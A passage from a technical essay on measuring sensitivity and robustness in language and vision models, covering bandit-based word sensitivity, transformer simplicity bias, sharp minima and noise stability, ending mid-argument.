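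This favours common words. Suppose each replacement has a 1 per cent chance of flipping the label, independently of the others. A visit then has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flip for a word in one sentence, 45 per cent for a word in six, and 99 per cent for a word in fifty. The result is closer to a worst-case measure than to an average. Even without step 5, including the highest reward would raise the estimate. For example, take a word that occurs in fifty sentences, where every replacement flips the label in one sentence and none does in the others. The average reward is 0.02, while the average of $L$ from the formula is about 0.12.

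The reward also differs from the variance that Hahn and colleagues use. Of their ten replacements for "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", two were "funny" again. Four of the other eight received negative scores, so SMAB's reward would be 0.5, close to their variance of 0.58. But when nearly every replacement flips the label, the reward is high and the variance is low. Counting flips is the more natural way to judge how easily a model's answer changes, although it treats a barely negative score like a strongly negative one.

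Repeated visits to a word may add little information. Pandey and colleagues write that in practice they use the masked model's top few suggestions, which would be the same each time. A word with any flip would then get $L=1$ on every visit, and its value would rise from 0.30 to 0.65, 0.77 and 0.83, towards 1. The value of a word without flips would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08, towards 0. A middle value would therefore reflect a small number of visits rather than moderate sensitivity.

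### The CheckList study

Nobody knows the true global sensitivity of a word, so Pandey and colleagues used test sentences where they could roughly predict which words should matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that is based on software testing. Its invariance tests change something that should not affect the answer, such as a person's name, while its directional tests make a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

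The study used 8,498 words and 34,486 sentences from 38 kinds of test, based on tweets to US airlines. The model was a version of RoBERTa trained to classify tweets by sentiment. With Thompson sampling, most words from the invariance tests had estimated sensitivities between 0 and 0.2, while those from the directional tests had a much wider range.

| Word | Type of test | Global sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
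| Newark | Invariance | 0.04 |
| Jeremy | Invariance | 0.09 |
| exceptional | Directional | 0.62 |
| creepy | Directional | 0.76 |
| @MZ0ql9 | Invariance | 0.93 |

A high score for "creepy" is not a sign of a fault, because the correct label may also change if the masked language model replaces the word with a compliment. The score for @MZ0ql9 is harder to explain, because it is a meaningless user handle that a test appended to a complaint about money wasted on a taxi.

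Ribeiro and colleagues found that adding random handles and web addresses changed the predictions of five sentiment models in 7.4 to 24.8 per cent of cases. SMAB instead replaces the handle with whatever the masked model suggests, which may be an ordinary word with a sentiment of its own. The classifier may not receive the original handle. The sample code in Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022) turns every handle into "@user" before classification, but Pandey and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

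Step 5 can turn a small effect into a high score. If the starting value is 0.30 and each of nine visits produces at least one flip, the global value becomes 0.93, even if only one replacement in ten flips the label. The score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is highly sensitive to the handle.

Pandey and colleagues also checked whether high-scoring words can flip labels in a test set of 1,800 items. Thompson sampling gave 104 words a score above 0.9, and about 83 of them (80 per cent) flipped the label in at least one sentence. This share rose with the score, so the ranking is informative. However, a word counts as a success if it flips the label in any one sentence, the same criterion that sets $L$ to 1. The test therefore does not show that a word with a score of 0.9 flips the label more often than one with 0.6.

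With UCB, every value was either below 0.1 or above 0.9. Pandey and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling suits the task better. Judging by the formulas, however, UCB may simply have come closer to the final yes-or-no answer, while Thompson sampling left many words at values in between. Words received about 23 visits each on average. After that many visits, UCB's usual bonus is still about 1, as large as the whole range of values, so UCB would keep returning to every word. If a word gives the same result on every visit, its value would move from 0.30 to either 0.97 or 0.01 after 23 visits.

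### Whether the bandit saves queries

Pairing each of the 8,498 words with every sentence it occurs in gives 52,359 pairs. Testing every pair with ten replacements takes about 524,000 labels, plus 34,486 for the original sentences. SMAB made 200,000 visits. Step 4 uses the highest reward among a word's sentences, so each visit requires labels for all of them, about six sentences on average. If the visits were spread evenly across the words and the program labelled everything afresh each time, it would need about 12 million labels. Storing the results avoids repeated labelling, but the bandit then saves queries only by never visiting some words, and those words keep their random starting values.

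The bandit method needs less computation than block sensitivity mainly because it tests only single words, not groups of words. Pandey and colleagues say that the computation for block sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the text. This is true of a full search but not of the restricted search that Hahn and colleagues ran.

A bandit is also better at finding the best arms than at measuring all of them. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) show in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* that estimating every average equally well requires sampling each arm in proportion to its variance. For a yes-or-no result with probability $g$, the variance is $g(1-g)$, so a word with $g=0.5$ needs about five times as many trials as one with $g=0.95$. Thompson sampling instead favours words with $g$ near 1. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning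 in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026) likewise evaluates a sampling method by its least certain average, which is the relevant standard when every word's score matters.

SMAB's version of Thompson sampling favours high scores more strongly than the standard version. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes the standard version, in which an arm with $S$ successes and $F$ failures has the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(S+1,F+1)$. This distribution narrows as results accumulate, and after 50 successes and 50 failures its standard deviation is 0.05. SMAB uses $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is the word's current global value, which is the natural reading, this distribution does not narrow with more visits, and at $\alpha=0.5$ its standard deviation is always 0.35. The number drawn for a word at 0.9 is above 0.99 about 62 per cent of the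 time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a word at 0.1. With thousands of words competing, one with a low starting value may therefore never be visited. Starting values average 0.25, so some low scores for names and places may just be starting values.

Even with standard Thompson sampling or UCB, averages from a bandit are biased downwards, as Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove under conditions that common bandit algorithms meet. An arm with lucky early results gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the truth. An arm with unlucky results gets few, and its average stays too low. For example, suppose two arms each pay out half the time. If a player tries each once and then repeats the one that did better, the average for each arm comes out at 0.44 instead of 0.5. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed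 bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula for an arm with true average $\mu$, observed average $\hat\mu$ and $N$ trials:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

They also show that picking the highest averages afterwards has the opposite effect, so the values of SMAB's top-scoring words could be too high or too low. Setting every positive $L$ to 1 probably matters far more than either bias.

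For a dataset of this size, testing every pair once and reporting the share of replacements that flip the label would be simpler. It would also avoid the random starting values, rounding and uneven sampling.

### Sensitivity as a stand-in for accuracy

Measuring accuracy normally requires gold labels, correct answers that people have supplied. Pandey and colleagues propose using word sensitivities where no such labels exist. They run SMAB on the same task in several languages, sort each language's global values into ten ranges, and compare the shares of words in each range with those for English. Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

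$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of shares. It is zero when they are identical.

Across eight languages other than English, the divergence had a correlation of −0.75 with the accuracy of mBERT, a multilingual model, at detecting hate speech. On XNLI, an entailment test, the correlation for mDeBERTa, another multilingual model, was −0.91 across five languages, and both correlations have a p-value of 0.03. So the more a language's sensitivities differed from those for English, the less accurate the model tended to be. Lu and colleagues found that higher sensitivity went with lower accuracy for prompts, but this result is different, because the divergence does not show whether words in the other language are more or less sensitive.

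With so few languages, the 95 per cent intervals for the correlations are wide, running from about −0.95 to −0.10 for hate speech and from −0.99 to −0.14 for XNLI. The five XNLI languages include English, whose divergence from itself is zero by definition. If the correlation were still −0.91 without English, its p-value would be about 0.09.

Both the masked model that writes the replacements and the classifier probably work less well in languages with less training text, which could also produce the correlation. Poor replacements would change the sensitivities, while the classifier's accuracy would fall for a separate reason. Pandey and colleagues report a similar correlation across classifiers within one language, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they caution that they have shown the relationship only under the conditions they tested. At best, the divergence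 could flag languages where a classifier needs checking. Estimating accuracy from it would still require gold labels in several languages.

### What single words miss

Pandey and colleagues intend global sensitivity to help find the smallest set of words whose replacement flips a label, and they used it with some success to generate adversarial text, meaning text altered to mislead a classifier. But scores for single words cannot show which words have to change together. For example, in the four-bit function that is true only on 1100 and 0011, every bit has an influence of 0.25, so ranking the bits by influence does not show which pairs flip the output at 0000.

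Likewise, the three adjectives in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" can each have a local sensitivity of zero, although the phrase as a whole is sensitive. A word's global sensitivity combines many sentences, so it can still be high if the word matters in other sentences, but it gives no information about this phrase.

Removing stopwords may hide other combinations. Many standard lists of stopwords include "not", and if SMAB's list does too, the algorithm never tests one of the words most likely to reverse a sentence's meaning. Adding "not" back would be easy, but testing pairs as well as single words would take about ten times as many queries for a sentence of 20 words, which has 190 pairs.

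## Whether low sensitivity makes a transformer robust

Average sensitivity can also describe a whole network, and several research groups have used it to compare transformers with other architectures. They found that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, and some offer this as a reason why transformers are robust. The tendency is clear on bit strings and images but less consistent on text. Whether low sensitivity makes a model robust depends on whether the correct answer should change with the input, which sensitivity does not measure.

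### Transformers and LSTMs on bit strings

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the flip rate $I[f]/n$, which is 1 for parity and averages 0.5 for functions drawn uniformly at random. For inputs longer than ten bits, they estimated it from 10,000 random strings per network. By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate is within 0.014 of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence.

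A network with random weights already computes some Boolean function, so they first looked at untrained networks. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low flip rates. LSTMs were considerably more sensitive, but less so than random functions. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity and the difference was smaller. The contrast was clearest for parity. Of 10 million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits, but none of 10 million transformers did.

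They then trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with labels chosen by coin toss. These labels have no pattern to learn, so the trained network's sensitivity shows how it labels strings it has not seen. Both started with insensitive functions and learned more sensitive ones as training went on. By the time they fitted every label, the transformers were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs.

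This preference helps or hurts depending on the function. The parity of 4 particular bits out of 40 has a flip rate of only 0.1. Transformers learned it from 30,000 examples, even when 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the examples and did little better than chance on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs succeeded and transformers struggled. In another experiment, the first of 30 bits determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs learned the strings labelled by the full parity, and transformers learned those labelled by the four-bit parity.

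Resistance to wrong training labels is a kind of robustness, but it differs from giving the same answer when an input changes. Bhattamishra and colleagues also caution that the preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers do well on the four-bit parity.

On real text, the difference in sensitivity between the transformers and the LSTMs disappeared. Each word in two collections of film reviews was replaced ten times with a random word from the vocabulary, to see how often the predicted label changed. In a second test, Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) was added to the word's embedding. Sensitivity again rose during training. Models that were more sensitive to random words had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but sensitivity to noise on the embeddings was not related to this gap.

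### Noise on patches and embeddings

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, argue that sensitivity should describe how a function behaves close to an input, and that a random replacement word may be far from the original. They therefore add Gaussian noise to one token at a time. In an image, a token is a patch, a small block of pixels. In a text, it is the embedding of a word or piece of a word. If $X^{(t)}$ is the input $X$ with noise on token $t$, the sensitivity of a model $\Phi$ with $T$ tokens is

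$$S(\Phi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr\big[\Phi(X^{(t)})\neq\Phi(X)\big].$$

This measure is the flip rate with a noisy token in place of a changed bit. The table gives the values at the end of training. RoBERTa had no pretraining, so that the comparison with the LSTM would be fair.

| Data | Transformers | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.001 and 0.005 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
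| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.010 | Convolutional network 0.045, two simple networks 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet, pretrained models | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformer is the least sensitive network in every row, but values can be compared only within a row because the strength of the noise differs between the image datasets. ConvMixer serves as a control because it also divides images into patches but has no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. It is about as sensitive as an ordinary convolutional network, so dividing images into patches does not explain the transformer's low sensitivity. The gap between architectures is smaller when the noise covers the whole input at once.

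The two text results conflict with what Bhattamishra and colleagues found for film reviews. They also added noise to embeddings, with the same variance of 15, so the type of noise cannot fully explain the conflict. Vasudeva and colleagues used other datasets and rescaled the embeddings first, so that the noise would have a similar relative size in both networks. No experiment shows which of these differences matters. A noisy embedding does not correspond to any actual word, and adding the noise requires access to the inside of the model, so someone with black-box access can add noise to an image but cannot repeat the text measurement.

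A small artificial task gives more direct evidence that a transformer tends to learn the less sensitive of two rules. Each input contained some tokens that always matched its label and a larger group in which most tokens matched it, so a model could predict the label from either the reliable tokens or the majority of the larger group. In one version, there were three reliable tokens and the larger group split three to two. Replacing one token with a random one could overturn the majority but not the reliable tokens. The majority rule had a sensitivity of 0.29 and the reliable-token rule had a sensitivity of 0, and a one-layer transformer relied on the reliable tokens. In the second version, there was only one reliable token and the larger group split twelve to five. The majority rule now had a sensitivity of 0, and the transformer used it instead.

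### Damaged photographs and flat minima

Vasudeva and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs with 14 kinds of computer-generated damage, such as blur, noise and weather effects, that do not confuse people. Two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all 14 kinds. But the transformers differ from the other two networks in much more than sensitivity, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that lower sensitivity made them more robust.

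They therefore also varied sensitivity within one architecture. They trained one transformer on extra, noisy copies of the images with the original labels, and another with a penalty that grew when noise on a random patch changed its output. Both became less sensitive and more accurate on the damaged photographs, particularly those with noise or blur. The improvement on blurred images is better evidence that lower sensitivity helps, because both treatments used noise but neither used blur.

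Even so, the test favours low sensitivity by design, because the damage never changes the correct label. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after blurring, so any change from a correct answer is an error.

The same experiment produced flatter minima. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss, and a minimum is a setting where small adjustments no longer reduce it. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights make little difference. At a sharp one, they make a large difference. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a change in the input is equivalent to a change in the weights:

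$$\theta\cdot(x+\Delta x)=(\theta+\Delta\theta)\cdot x,\qquad \Delta\theta=\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta x}{\|x\|^2}\,x.$$

A transformer is not linear, so Vasudeva and colleagues measured the effect directly by adding random noise to the weights. With the sensitivity penalty, the average change in the output fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of predictions that changed fell from 53 to 40 per cent. The drop in changed predictions is the more reliable sign of a flatter minimum, because a network can reduce the change in its output just by producing smaller outputs.

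They also prove a bound for Boolean functions. If $y$ is a noisy copy of a random input $x$, keeping each bit with probability $\rho$ and otherwise redrawing it, then

$$\Pr[f(x)\neq f(y)]\le\tfrac12\big(1-\rho^{\,s(f)^2}\big),$$

where $s(f)$ is the maximum sensitivity. The square comes from Huang's theorem. With $\rho=0.8$, the bound is 10 per cent for a maximum sensitivity of 1, which is exact for a function that copies one bit. For a maximum sensitivity of 2 it is 30 per cent, although three-bit majority changes its output only 14 per cent of the time. At 5 it has reached 49.8 per cent, no better than what one would expect from a function whose two outputs were unrelated. The bound is therefore informative only for functions with very low maximum sensitivity.

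### Why sensitive functions have sharp minima

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin prove that for transformers on long inputs, high sensitivity makes a sharp minimum unavoidable. Take a transformer that computes $f$ and add a random vector of length $r$ to its weights. Let $L_{r,n}$ be the average squared change in its output over all inputs of $n$ bits. If the outputs are $+1$ and $-1$, then

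$$\lim_{r\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,L_{r,n}\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{I[f]}{n}-c,$$

where $c$ is negligible for wide networks. The right-hand side is essentially the flip rate on very long inputs. (Where a quantity settles down to a limit, its liminf is just that limit.)

For parity, the flip rate is always 1. Replacing every output of $+1$ or $-1$ with 0 would give an average squared change of 1 and erase all the information in the answer. So however small the change to the weights, some inputs are long enough for it to ruin the computation. For majority and for a function that copies the first bit, the flip rate approaches zero, so the theorem has no consequences for them.

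Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit out of $n$ tends to move a transformer's internal values by only about $1/n$. For a change in any single bit to change the output, the network has to magnify these small differences. Layer normalisation, which divides a set of values by their standard deviation, can do this if the standard deviation is close to zero. But a slight random change to the weights usually makes the standard deviation larger, and the magnification is lost.

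Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and almost constant for majority and for copying the first bit. They also trained transformers on some of the input-output pairs of a random ten-bit function. The transformers learned functions less sensitive than the original, and new transformers that fitted these functions had flatter minima than those that fitted the original.

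The theorem shows that a highly sensitive function must have a sharp minimum, but not that an insensitive one must have a flat minimum. It also concerns robustness to changes in the weights, which users of a finished model do not normally make, and it applies to a network that computes its answer in one pass. When the model instead wrote down the parity so far after each bit, each step depended only on the previous result and the next bit, and sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits.

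Kövér and colleagues extend this work from average sensitivity to the number of inputs with sensitivity 0. They prove that a transformer with $L$ layers of width $D$ and random weights has, with probability 1, at least

$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such inputs once $n$ is large enough. Parity and FIRST, their name for the function that copies the first bit, have none. Almost no setting of the weights can therefore compute either function on all sufficiently long inputs, even though FIRST has a very low average sensitivity. Majority has an enormous number of such inputs, so the theorem does not exclude it.

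In their experiments, transformers failed on parity but learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem may hold only at much greater lengths. For a network with 32 layers of width 4,096, the dimensions of the language model LLaMA 7B, the exponent is about 59. For inputs of between 2 and about 534 bits, $n^{59}$ exceeds the number of possible inputs, so the guarantee cannot hold. At 1,000 bits it would cover only about one input in $10^{124}$. The theorem is a striking result about the geometry of the weights, but it provides no assurance about typical inputs. The low sensitivity that Kövér and colleagues measured in random transformers goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

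### Learning the wrong function from noisy inputs

The preference for insensitive functions can also lead a transformer to learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied training data whose labels are correct but whose inputs contain errors. They draw a random string $x$, compute its label $f(x)$, and flip each bit of $x$ with probability $p$ to get a noisy string $z$. They train the network only on $z$ and the label, and test whether it learns $f$, which would give the right answers on clean inputs.

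However, $f$ may not be the best predictor of the label from $z$. The best predictor weights every string that could have produced $z$ by its probability and outputs the more likely label. This is in effect a vote among nearby inputs, which tends to smooth away isolated exceptions. For a random function on many bits, a bit-flip probability of 0.2 lowers the best predictor's expected flip rate from 0.50 to about 0.34.

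Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are unusual because each function is itself the best predictor of its value from noisy inputs. When the label was the majority of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. The results were much worse for 3,200 random functions of a few bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but often gave wrong answers on clean ones. These errors became more common as the gap in sensitivity between $f$ and the best predictor grew.

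Any learner that minimises its error on noisy data will learn another function instead of $f$ if that function predicts better, so that pattern alone does not show that the preference for low sensitivity is the cause. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a "trap", a function that predicts the noisy data almost as well as the best predictor but is much more sensitive. They chose a function of eight bits that is true when exactly three or four of them are true, and set $p=0.2$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the correct label is true for each noisy input.

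| True bits in the noisy input | Chance that the correct label is true | Trap function | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | at most 34% | false | false |
| 2 | 52% | false | true |
| 3 | 64% | true | true |
| 4 | 59% | true | true |
| 5 | 42% | false | false |
| 6 to 8 | at most 24% | false | false |

The two functions differ only on inputs with exactly two true bits, where the two labels are almost equally likely. On noisy data, the trap function is right 62.0 per cent of the time and the best predictor 62.4 per cent. Their average sensitivities are further apart, at 3.5 and 2.625. The best predictor is less sensitive because its boundary lies between one and two true bits, where there are fewer strings than at the boundary between two and three.

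The transformers converged on the best predictor and so failed to learn the trap function. The LSTMs also failed, because they memorised the training data. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards sensitivity. Their abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula has the opposite sign, and their argument only works with that sign. With this term, transformers learned the correct function, but only when the reward was neither too weak nor too strong.

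This is good evidence that the preference for low sensitivity contributes to the failure. It is not the only cause, since the best predictor is still slightly more accurate on noisy data. However, detecting that advantage from the labels at the usual 95 per cent level would take roughly 28,000 examples, so with less data the learner's own preference is likely to determine which function it learns. Where the accuracies were far apart, as for the majority of 4 bits out of 30 with $p=0.32$, rewarding sensitivity did not help.

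By the usual measure of sensitivity, the transformer that learned the wrong function is more robust than one that learned the right one. Changing one of the eight relevant bits at random alters its answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the right function. But it gives the wrong answer on 28 of the 256 possible clean inputs, or 11 per cent. The experiment used heavy noise and artificial functions, so it does not show how often ordinary training data would cause the same failure.

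### A robustness score and its relation to sensitivity

Researchers in security want to know how often an attacker can change a model's decision. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, considers a model $h$ that always returns the same decision for the same input. Its robustness score $R_{class}(h)$ is the expected probability that the decision survives a small perturbation of the input. Its vulnerability $V(h)$ is what the success rate of a given family of attacks estimates. For localised attacks, Maloyan proves that

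$$V(h)\le 1-R_{class}(h).$$

The connection with sensitivity is clearest for a Boolean function and a perturbation that flips one random bit, where the score is one minus the flip rate, $R_{class}=1-I[f]/n$. An attack that flips one random bit succeeds at exactly the flip rate, and the inequality holds.

An attacker who can choose the bit does better. Let $V^*$ be the share of inputs where at least one single change flips the output. The sensitivity of each such input lies between 1 and $n$, and it follows that

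$$1-R_{class}\ \le\ V^*\ \le\ n\,(1-R_{class}).$$

Against this attacker, one minus the average score is a lower bound on vulnerability instead of an upper bound. For example, a function that copies one of 100 bits has a score of 0.99, but the attacker always succeeds. An upper bound like Maloyan's therefore holds only if the attacks are no more effective than the perturbations behind the score, or if the score counts the worst allowed change to each input instead of a typical one.

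Where the inequality applies, a high score rules out frequent success by the attacks it covers, so frequent success proves that the score is low. In Maloyan's experiments, a search algorithm succeeded in up to 73.8 per cent of attacks on the language model Gemma-3-4B, which was judging other models' answers. If those attacks meet the theorem's assumptions, the judge's score is at most 0.262. A low success rate proves much less, because the attacks may only have been weak.

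The inequality does not include the correct decision, so a judge that gives every answer the same grade has a perfect score of 1 and a vulnerability of 0. Maloyan similarly notes, when discussing committees of models, that a proof that majority voting improves accuracy does not by itself establish robustness.

### Zero sensitivity and wrong answers

A constant function has zero sensitivity, but it is wrong half the time on a balanced yes-or-no task. Noisy data can make a constant function the best one to learn. Suppose the correct label is the AND of three bits and each bit of the input flips with probability 0.25. Even when the noisy input is 111, the chance that the original was 111 is only $0.75^3$, or 42 per cent, so the best predictor always answers "false". It is right seven times out of eight but never detects an input whose correct label is "true".

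To say anything about useful robustness, a bound has to include accuracy. Peters and colleagues give one that does. If a model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of clean inputs and has average sensitivity $I$, then with bit-flip probability $p$ its error on noisy inputs, compared with the correct labels of the clean ones, is at most

$$\varepsilon+p\,I.$$

Low sensitivity helps an accurate model stay accurate on noisy inputs, but it does not correct the errors a model makes on clean ones. For the trap function with $p=0.01$, a model that learned the correct function has no error on clean inputs ($\varepsilon=0$) and an error of at most 3.5 per cent on noisy ones. The less sensitive predictor has an error of 11 per cent on clean inputs, and the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 8 per cent on its error with noise. The correct model is therefore the better choice when noise is rare, even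 though it is more sensitive.

A single sensitivity figure also mixes two kinds of mistakes. Suppose a perturbation changes the correct answer with probability $q$. Let $a$ be how often the model's answer changes when it should not, and $b$ how often it stays the same when it should change. The model's flip rate is then

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,(1-b).$$

With $q=0.3$, a perfect model has a flip rate of 0.30 and a constant model has a flip rate of 0. A model with $a=0.15$ and $b=0.35$ also has a flip rate of 0.30, although it reacts to 15 per cent of irrelevant changes and misses 35 per cent of relevant ones. A flip rate that is low or matches the task therefore doesn't prove that a model is good. Only $a$ measures a lack of robustness, and estimating it requires perturbations that preserve meaning, such as mild blur on a photograph or a faithful rewording of a prompt.

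The two kinds of sensitivity can differ greatly in the same model, as an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues shows. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It fitted the training examples early but did badly on new ones until about epoch 9,800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its sensitivity to slight noise on the numbers' embeddings had already started falling at about epoch 3,000. But replacing either number with a different one from 0 to 112 always changes the correct remainder. A perfect model of this task would therefore give the same answer when slight noise is added and a different answer whenever one of the numbers is replaced.

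## Noise stability as an alternative to average sensitivity

Average sensitivity is measured by changing one part of an input at a time. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue that this makes it a poor measure of how simple a transformer's function is. They also object that it does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs, such as the embeddings inside a language model, and that it gives far too loose a limit on how many tokens matter. They propose noise stability instead, which measures how strongly the outputs agree when noise disturbs every position at once.

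### Light and heavy noise

At a correlation of $\rho=0.9$, each bit keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a random one, so it changes 5 per cent of the time. The Fourier expansions of three-bit majority and parity give

$$\mathrm{Stab}_{0.9}[\mathrm{Maj}]=\tfrac34(0.9)+\tfrac14(0.9)^3\approx0.857,\qquad \mathrm{Stab}_{0.9}[\mathrm{Parity}]=0.9^3=0.729.$$

The probability that the output changes is half the difference between 1 and the stability, or about 0.07 for majority and 0.14 for parity. We can check the parity value directly, because parity changes when exactly one bit or all three bits change, which has probability $3(0.05)(0.95)^2+0.05^3\approx0.136$.

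Parity is about twice as fragile as majority by this measure, and its average sensitivity is also twice as high (3 against 1.5). The two measures agree because average sensitivity is the slope of noise stability at the point where there is no noise:

$$\frac{d}{d\rho}\,\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f]\Big|_{\rho=1}=\sum_S|S|\hat f(S)^2=I[f].$$

Noise stability and average sensitivity are closely related when the noise is light. If each of $n$ bits changes with probability $1/n$, an average of one bit in total, then the probability that the output changes is between 43 and 100 per cent of the flip rate $I[f]/n$. O'Donnell gives this bound as an exercise. Under heavier noise, functions with the same average sensitivity can differ in noise stability.

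| Function | Average sensitivity | Chance of a changed output at ρ = 0.9 | Chance of a changed output at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 5% | 25% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 3 | 14% | 44% |
| Parity of 8 bits | 8 | 28% | 50% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8 | 14% | 33% |

Parity of 8 bits and majority of 101 bits have almost the same average sensitivity, but at $\rho=0.9$ parity changes its output twice as often. Average sensitivity multiplies the weight on each Fourier term by the term's degree, so majority's small weight on terms of very high degree adds a lot to it. That same weight has little effect on noise stability, because noise can reduce a term's contribution by at most its weight.

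However, noise stability at a single noise level can also miss differences between functions. At $\rho=0.9$, parity of 3 bits and majority of 101 bits have nearly the same noise stability, although their average sensitivities are 3 and about 8. Majority is less stable than parity under lighter noise but more stable under heavier noise, so a ranking by noise stability at one noise level may not hold at another.

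### Noise on real-valued inputs

For real-valued inputs, Haris and colleagues replace the random bits with Gaussian numbers, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy copy mixes the input $X$ with independent Gaussian noise $Z$:

$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,\qquad \mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)].$$

The square root keeps the variance of $Y$ at 1. Hermite polynomials, which for one variable begin $1$, $x$ and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, take over the role of the products of bits. Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated under the bell curve, so stability again splits into separate terms:

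$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\sum_\alpha\rho^{|\alpha|}\tilde f(\alpha)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ lists the degree of a term in each variable, $|\alpha|$ is the total, and $\tilde f(\alpha)$ is the term's coefficient.

Degree has a different meaning in the Gaussian version. For bits, a term of degree 15 combines 15 positions, but a Hermite term of degree 15 can involve a single variable. For example, the sign of one Gaussian variable has weight on every odd degree. At $\rho=0.9$ its output changes with probability $\arccos(0.9)/\pi$, or 14 per cent, by Sheppard's formula. O'Donnell and Tan use the same formula to find the noise stability of majority on many bits. Low degree in the Gaussian version therefore means that a function is smooth, not that it combines few tokens.

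Average sensitivity has several real-valued versions, which measure different things, so the objection that it has no natural one is only partly right. *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions* defines influence for independent inputs of any kind, including numbers and words. Its definition is essentially the single-word variance of Hahn and colleagues, averaged over texts. In *Geometric influences* (2009), Nathan Keller, Elchanan Mossel and Arnab Sen object that the earlier definitions lack a geometric meaning for continuous inputs, and propose one that has it. For a monotone set, their influences add up to the size of the set's boundary. Haris and colleagues use the form of this measure for smooth functions, in which the influence of input $i$ is the average size of the derivative, $\mathbb{E}|\partial_i f|$.

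Noise stability also needs care when the outputs are not just $+1$ and $-1$, as one of Haris and colleagues' own formulas shows. ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. For two Gaussian inputs with correlation $\rho$, its stability is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho(\pi-\arccos\rho)\Big).$$

ReLU's noise stability is 0.455 at $\rho=0.9$. Two identical inputs score only 0.5, the average square of ReLU's output. Dividing 0.455 by 0.5 gives 0.91, slightly more than the correlation of the inputs. The layer therefore makes the numbers smaller without making them less stable, although Haris and colleagues conclude that layers with ReLU dampen stability.

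Unrelated inputs still score 0.16, or 0.32 of the maximum, because ReLU's average output is positive. Any function with a large average output looks stable for the same reason. Subtracting the average and dividing by the variance corrects this.

Scale also matters when Haris and colleagues apply their formulas layer by layer to a deep transformer. They predicted that its stability would settle at a positive value, but in their simulations it fell to zero whenever the weights made the outputs smaller at each layer. They attribute this partly to the shrinking outputs.

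### How stability limits high-degree terms

The main theoretical argument for noise stability is that a high value leaves little room for high-degree terms. Let $W_k$ be the total squared weight of the terms of degree $k$, and write $\|f\|^2$ for the sum of all the weights. Suppose the stability is $(1-\delta)\|f\|^2$, so that noise removes a share $\delta$. A term of degree $k$ loses a share $1-\rho^k$ of its weight, and every term of degree $T$ or higher loses at least $1-\rho^T$. Therefore

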